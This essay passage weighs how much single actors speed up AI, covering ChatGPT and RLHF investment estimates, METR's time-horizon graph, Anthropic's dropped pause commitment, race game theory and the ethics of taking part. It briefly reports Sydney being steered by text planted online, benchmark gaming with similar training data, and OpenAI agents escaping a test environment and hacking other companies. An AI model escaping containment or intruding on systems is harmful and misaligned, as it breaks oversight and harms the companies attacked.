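Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to ordinary people and making it free and easy to use. Most people also hadn't noticed how good language models had become since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did on 14 March 2023. He thought it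 reasonable to call the release of ChatGPT a really destructive decision, but not to treat it as adding $10 billion of investment that nobody would otherwise have made.

The timing partly supports him. Ouyang and colleagues published their method in March 2022, when OpenAI was already selling models trained to follow instructions. OpenAI had RLHF for at least eight months before it released a chatbot, so RLHF wasn't the last thing it needed. But the timing isn't enough to separate the effect of the chat interface from that of better training, because text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT. One commenter had found the older model's conversation unimpressive in small tests, and noticed on the day of ChatGPT's release that ChatGPT was much better. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying and with a worse interface.

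In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Within days it was insulting and threatening some users, who called it Sydney after its internal name. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it on conversations without RLHF. If that guess was right, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what companies would have had to sell without RLHF, and it was "economically unviable".

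Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot didn't do even though they were trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer its answers by putting text online for it to find, an attack ChatGPT didn't face. Microsoft kept the product running by limiting conversation length, and later confirmed that the chatbot used GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's. With so many differences, we can't tell from one bad chatbot how well careful supervised training would have worked.

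Another participant suggested that the two training methods differ only modestly in the quality of their good answers, but more in how often they produce terrible ones. This would explain why the benchmarks show little difference. It also supports Habryka's position, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers. RLHF may have done more to make OpenAI and its competitors willing to release a chatbot than to impress the public.

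### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The two disagreed less once they quantified the effect. Christiano asked Habryka how much he thought the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest coming from inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought annual investment could easily vary by 50%, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. On those estimates, product success accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that amount.

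Christiano had used a much narrower definition of AI investment. Under the broad definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and he was probably happy to accept that figure. He estimated that such an increase would make AGI arrive one to two weeks earlier, or less than a week earlier if the increase lasted only a year.

He gave no formula, but the earlier model of exponential growth comes close to his figures. If spending grows by a factor *g* each year, a lasting increase of a fraction *e* puts the field ahead by

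speed-up = ln(1 + *e*)/ln *g* years

If spending triples every year, a 2% increase equals about seven days of growth and a 5% increase about 16. If it grows by only 50% a year, the same increases equal 18 and 44 days. In the model, spending alone sets the pace of progress, so the true effect should be smaller.

Published figures suggest that Habryka's guess was reasonable for his broad definition. Stanford University's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI in 2023 at about $190 billion. About $96 billion of that was private investment, which is very close to his guess for new companies. The total includes mergers and share sales but leaves out most of what large technology companies spend on their own AI projects. Adding that spending would probably bring the total well within his range.

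Much less of the money went into AI that leads towards AGI. One commenter doubted that the big companies could usefully spend as much as Habryka thought. If four companies invested $50 billion each, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of an entire staff of 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. If all $10 billion of ChatGPT's effect were added to that smaller total, spending would rise by 20%. Assuming spending triples each year, the formula would then give a speed-up of nearly nine weeks. But some of the money would have gone to start-ups and applications that do little to advance the best models.

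Habryka similarly guessed that each dollar drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of that money would go to companies trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka raised this to eight to 16 weeks to account for further investment and the small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

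| What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 2–5% more investment for one year (Christiano) | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more investment, lasting (Christiano) | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT as a whole (Christiano) | 1–4 weeks |
| Lasting increase with Habryka's multiplier | 3–10 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT as a whole (Habryka) | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 (Christiano) | A few days |

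After analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. That would be about $15 billion, or 3% to 7.5% of his total.

All these figures depend heavily on how soon someone else would have had the same success. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to AI anyway, ChatGPT brought the extra spending forward by 104 days. If progress rises in proportion to spending, 2% to 5% more spending over that period adds only two to five days of progress. The estimate in weeks holds only if the next striking product would have taken longer to arrive, or if the race, having started early, stayed ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The second is quite plausible, since large companies rarely cancel a new AI division just because a rival's product would have arrived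 a few months later.

The original RLHF research had an even smaller effect. Even on Habryka's figures, half of ChatGPT's speed-up is four to eight weeks, and that compares a world with RLHF to one without it, whereas Christiano's work from 2017 to 2020 only made RLHF available sooner. Christiano guesses that this work, including early training of language models, brought powerful AI closer by a few days, which is consistent with his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's release. He isn't a neutral judge of his own research, but Habryka's figures would also be much smaller if other researchers would have developed RLHF within a year or two.

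Christiano also thought that drawing the world's attention to AI a week earlier might not be a bad thing. Few people were doing anything to reduce the risks from AI in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. Habryka was more worried that Google and Microsoft had taken notice. He considered them less careful than the leaders of the smaller AI companies, and expected regulation to be harder once two of the world's largest companies were competing to build AGI. Another participant suggested that big companies might instead welcome rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, and that sudden breakthroughs would frighten the public into supporting regulation.

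### Investors and METR's graph

A similar dispute now surrounds METR, whose best-known work measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A graph published in March 2025 showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. METR made the graph to warn people how quickly AI was improving, but rapid improvement is also good news for investors.

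*2026*, an essay by the prominent venture capital firm Sequoia, calls the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR's figures as evidence. It extrapolates the trend to agents that can do a day's work by 2028 and a century's work by 2037, and urges founders to plan for them.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), written by someone who built one of METR's test tasks and is now less proud of it, gives several other examples. An article in *The Atlantic* used the graph as evidence that AI is not a financial bubble. An OpenAI employee joked online that global stock markets depend on it. The essay concludes that the graph probably increases the risk from AI, because investors and AI companies can act on it more easily than the public can.

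Investors can cite the graph without having invested because of it. Sequoia's partners could also see that coding agents had improved sharply in the previous few weeks, and investors often look for a chart to justify an investment they already want to make. Neither essay gives an example of an investor who would not have invested without METR's figures.

Sequoia also read more into the graph than METR intended. Sequoia predicts that agents will do these tasks "reliably", but METR's figure is for a 50% success rate. In a note published the same month (METR, 2026), one of the original researchers wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He stressed that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work by itself. Corrections like this one probably reach far fewer investors than the graph does.

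*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* also compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company invested enough to keep up with the curve. If AI companies treat METR's trend as a schedule, the graph could speed up progress even without attracting new investors. Companies could also target the test itself. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of the tasks are public, so a developer could raise its score by creating or buying training data for similar tasks.

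METR reports that time horizons grew roughly sixfold in the nine months after the graph came out. This is a doubling every three and a half months, twice as fast as the original trend. A more obvious explanation for the speedup than the graph is that developers had started training models to reason at length in 2024, before METR published anything about time horizons. The graph also cannot have caused the six years of progress that it described.

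A METR employee, speaking only for himself, listed signs that would show METR's time-horizon graph was mainly driving investment. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose between models by their time horizons, and leaked company plans would include targets such as a 16-hour time horizon by the second quarter. He saw none of these. Chipmakers could also use Moore's law to plan the next generation of chips together, which is much harder to do with time horizons. An employee of a frontier developer agreed that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with the company's interest in long tasks.

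If capital spending on AI, now close to $1 trillion a year, doubles every year, the conversion used for ChatGPT implies that the graph would have to raise spending by about 1.3%, or $13 billion a year, to bring AI forward by one week. An effect of this size seems unlikely because most of that spending comes from a few very large companies that can see their own sales and run their own tests. An increase of $1 billion would bring AI forward by about half a day.

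The case for publishing is that governments and the public have no such inside view. The METR employee argued that AI companies already believe AI could soon automate AI research and are openly working towards it, while most other people don't know it might be possible. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* adds that disputes about how well a company should protect its models usually depend on how dangerous those models are. A developer that underestimates its own model may also wrongly believe that its precautions are good enough. Policy groups do use the figures. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited them when it called for stronger safeguards.

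It is harder to show that this has changed what governments do. Many people who supported capability tests in 2023 hoped companies and governments would promise in advance to slow down if a test found certain dangerous abilities. One critic wrote in 2026 that almost nobody had made such promises and that the few who had came to regret it. A defender replied that people had wanted tests for several other reasons, and that support for slowing AI down by any means had been weaker than expected. Barnes describes METR's aim more modestly, as making sure that an AI catastrophe doesn't take the world by surprise and that good information is ready if politicians become more willing to act.

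Some of the benefit may therefore come years after the speed-up. METR's measurements will have been well worth half a day of lost time if a government one day relies on them to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Little will have been gained in return for even a small speed-up if no government ever does.

METR has tried to limit the hype by not ranking companies and by keeping many of its tasks private. It could also publish less often, but governments would then be less informed. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* recommends putting more effort into tests that give developers a safety goal, such as METR's work on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. When companies compete on such tests instead of for longer time horizons, they make their models easier to oversee rather than more capable.

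## When each developer reasons that stopping alone is pointless

A company can be replaceable in the same way as a researcher. If rivals would soon build much the same models anyway, a company worried about AI's dangers achieves little by stopping and gives up its revenue, research and influence over everyone else. Every other developer can reason the same way, so they may all keep up a pace that none of them would choose for the industry as a whole. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its main safety policy based on this reasoning.

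### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

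The commitment always had exceptions. The first version made one for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones. The exception was in a footnote, and many people understood the pause as a firm promise.

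Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good evidence that the risk was high. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, and governments had also moved slowly. One company might also be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable spy agencies is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

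Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the main argument against pausing alone, which is that if other developers went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of AI progress and the more careful could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

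An appendix to the policy sets out commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
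| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against even one careless competitor. Anthropic may still delay, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer, but it hasn't promised to. This situation may be close, since METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is near the "highly capable" threshold, though the estimate is very uncertain.

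Anthropic added a safeguard against using its rivals as an excuse. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it would break. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have meant stopping. They also value the regular risk reports that Anthropic now has to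 publish, although the company still largely judges its own work. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

Anthropic's two main rivals had already included similar exceptions in their policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether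 others did. Clauses like these allow each company to cite the others as its reason for doing less.

### How long one company's pause delays the frontier

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for a year just before reaching the next level of capability. If the rival continues independently, it reaches that level in four months, while the former leader takes twelve. The pause delays the frontier by four months and puts the former leader eight months behind.

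The delay is longer if the rival depends on the leader's results. Let *ℓ* be the leader's lead, *p* the length of its pause and *h* the extra time the rival needs without the leader's work to learn from. Then

delay = the smaller of *p* and *ℓ* + *h*

| Who pauses, and for how long | Help the rival loses | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, six weeks | None | 6 weeks |
| The leader, one year | None | 4 months |
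| The leader, one year | 3 months | 7 months |
| Every developer, one year | Does not matter | 1 year |

These are upper limits, because the leader's customers, staff and spare chips may go to the rival. If they help the rival arrive a month sooner, the four-month delay shrinks to three.

A pause delays progress only until the nearest developer that keeps going catches up with the leader. If the nearest rival is four months behind and another company is five months behind, persuading the rival to join the pause adds only one month. If everyone within ten months of the leader joins, the delay is ten months. The first developer to pause therefore seems to achieve little, and even after others have joined, one holdout can undo much of the delay.

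In late 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

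The effect on the frontier is probably much smaller than six weeks, since Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, has also modelled stronger measures. One is a waiting period after training, during which a company can't use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Another is a cap on the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate the effect of a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

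| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year |

All these figures come from one group's models and have wide uncertainty ranges. But they suggest that slowing research matters far more than postponing a training run.

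Outsiders also can't easily tell what a company would have done without the pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computing power for later stages of training anyway. In that case, the pause could cause almost no delay. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

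A pause may have a larger effect by changing what rivals do. Williams and Freund think that a pause under the old policy would have credibly signaled serious risk and could have led others to act. If, for illustration, a six-week delay at one company had a 5% chance of leading to a one-year slowdown across the industry, the average slowdown would be 18 days, several times the direct effect in Lifland's model. But a pause could also encourage a rival to hurry while the leader is idle.

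### The race as a game

Another commenter on the same post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter argued that leaving the race is a bad bet for a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does.

We can model this as a game between two developers, A and B. Each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of going well and its rival's has a 60% chance. If both continue, each is equally likely to finish first, so both put the chance of a good outcome at 70%. Suppose both think that chance would be 95% if they paused together. Each cell below gives A's estimate and then B's.

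| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 70%, 70% | 80%, 60% |
| A pauses | 60%, 80% | 95%, 95% |

If B continues, A does better to continue, because 70% is more than 60%. If B pauses, A does better to pause. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both companies want the same outcome, but neither should pause unless it trusts the other enough. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is better when

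95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80*q* + 70(1 − *q*)

which means *q* has to be above 40%. With four rivals who decide independently, and if a single holdout spoils the pause, A has to think each of them is about 80% likely to join.

Profit can make the problem much harder. Suppose each company values being alone at the frontier as much as a 20-point increase in the chance that AI goes well. Continuing while the other pauses is worth 100, which is more than the 95 from pausing together. Each company does better to continue whatever the other does, even though both prefer a joint pause to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation. To solve it, the companies need both trust and some penalty for breaking an agreement to pause.

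The argument for staying in the race depends on each company's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and they can't all be right. If the chance of a good outcome is 70% no matter who builds the AI, a company doesn't lower that chance by pausing alone. Distrust of other developers helped to create OpenAI, and it probably makes the leaders of OpenAI's rivals too sure of their own judgement.

The game also takes the speed of the race as given. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works better from the lead but acknowledges that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing leads others to race, and that the company could promote good practices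 from second place. If Mowshowitz is right, a company that drops out removes its own work and also some of the pressure on its rivals, so the simple calculation above underestimates the delay.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a formal model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

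Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The second team can win only by accepting a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. Winning is then worth at most about *s* − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader takes more precautions than this, the second team will skip precautions to overtake it. A leader with a lead of 0.5 can therefore take only half of the possible precautions when *e* is 1, and faces a 50% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, it can take all of them.

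With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five, because the gap between the top two tends to be smaller when there are more teams. So in this model, an extra safety-minded competitor can make the race more dangerous even if it is as careful as everyone else. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the two-team figure to 23%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. If neither of the two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls from 42% to zero. Cutting corners would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, and would make every win less valuable. Publishing comparisons of AI models might still be useful, because real companies can make agreements, unlike the teams in this study. They can't enforce an agreement to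 slow down without knowing what the others are doing.

The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release many models, learn from accidents and can change course. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally. But they argue that if the advantage is that large, the losing country might go to war to prevent defeat, the winner might lose control of such a powerful system, and whoever controlled it could escape democratic limits. They conclude that both governments should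 prefer joint restraint to winning, which makes the race a trust dilemma and cooperation achievable.

The argument concerns how governments should rank the outcomes and doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It also holds only if both governments take the danger seriously. A government confident that it can control its own superintelligence may still prefer to win the race, and then the prisoner's dilemma returns.

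### Asking for a way to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask for a slowdown now.

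The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 signed anonymously. The total later reached 1,324, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and John Schulman, whom Christiano named as his likely replacement on RLHF. Some signers are recruiters and salespeople rather than researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

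The signers accept much of the case for replaceability. They write that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Barnett and colleagues start from a similar premise and conclude that people might as well help build the technology, while the signers conclude that companies need a way to stop at the same time. The premise fits both conclusions because replaceability describes what happens when one company withdraws and the others don't. In the example above, a pause by one company delays the frontier by four months, and a pause by all of them delays it by twelve.

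Schulman signed partly because the statement creates common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the others are worried and knows that they know it. In the trust dilemma, this can raise *q* without changing anyone's payoffs. But signing is easy, and employees can't commit their company to a pause, so the statement is weaker evidence of what the companies would do than of what their staff want.

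Companies and governments have since taken some steps. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help verify any later agreement. It also calls for coordination first between companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. Amodei says some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An agreement on how to slow down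 is still some way off, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes how hard it will be to get every frontier developer to accept the same approach.

The calculation for a leader's pause also applies to countries. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, if every American company paused for a year, the frontier would be delayed by at most six to twelve months if Chinese developers carried on independently, and by longer if they depend on American models to make progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow its research and keep its lead because its more important advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. With that much hardware, it could catch up quickly when it resumed.

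Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

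### Whether "someone else would do it" justifies taking part

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such objections and will probably pursue the research more eagerly. Judged only by results, taking the job seems obviously right. Williams thought this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. A person who always does whatever best offsets other people's plans may have to abandon the convictions that matter most to him.

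George's case is simpler than an AI researcher's because there is exactly one job and someone will certainly fill it. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company may leave the field slightly smaller, and people who start a new AI company add a competitor. Part of George's reason for accepting is also that he would do less harm than his replacement. An AI company that makes this argument has to show that it is more careful than the company that would take its place, and that it will remain so under commercial pressure. George might do less harm at first and still become as eager as the other chemist within ten years.

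In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover separated two claims that people often confuse. One is that someone else will do the same thing anyway, and the other is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test the second claim, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits develop doubts, so the next week each takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm even when nobody could detect that share.

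Small speed-ups add up in the same way. In the earlier illustration, a typical researcher's absence would delay AI by four minutes a year. Four minutes for each of 5,000 researchers comes to nearly two weeks. If they all left together, the delay would be far longer, because nobody would remain to take over their work.

A small effect is also as good or bad per minute as a large one, if the benefits and harms of delay are roughly proportional to its length. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, or about 1.2% of the world's population for each year. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should therefore welcome a year's delay if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 1.2 percentage points, and otherwise oppose it. The same test applies to a four-minute delay, with a proportionally smaller threshold.

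Glover's argument doesn't settle the case where someone else would do the same thing, because the bean would then be taken anyway. He thought that people who judge acts by their results sometimes have to accept this excuse, after allowing for side effects such as the example an act sets. Derek Parfit was less willing to accept it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither killer changes the outcome, but it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

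He limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For AI, this might be every developer within a year of the frontier. If their race leads to a disaster that a joint pause would have prevented, none can excuse itself by pointing out that the others would have continued.

Parfit's principle is less helpful to a company deciding what to do now. In the game above, pausing alone lowers the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 60% by the company's own estimate. If that estimate is right, leaving the race to avoid sharing the blame makes everyone less safe, but if it is wrong, staying in the race helps cause the danger the company fears. Either way, the company has a strong reason to make a joint pause more likely, for example by letting outsiders check its work, supporting binding rules and saying publicly what it would do if its rivals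 agreed to stop.

If a company continues only because its rivals would continue anyway, it should welcome a law that stops them all. Williams and Freund applied this test to Anthropic in early 2026 and found that its efforts to win stronger regulation seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for. Amodei's November proposals go further. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block the training or release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, including Anthropic's own.
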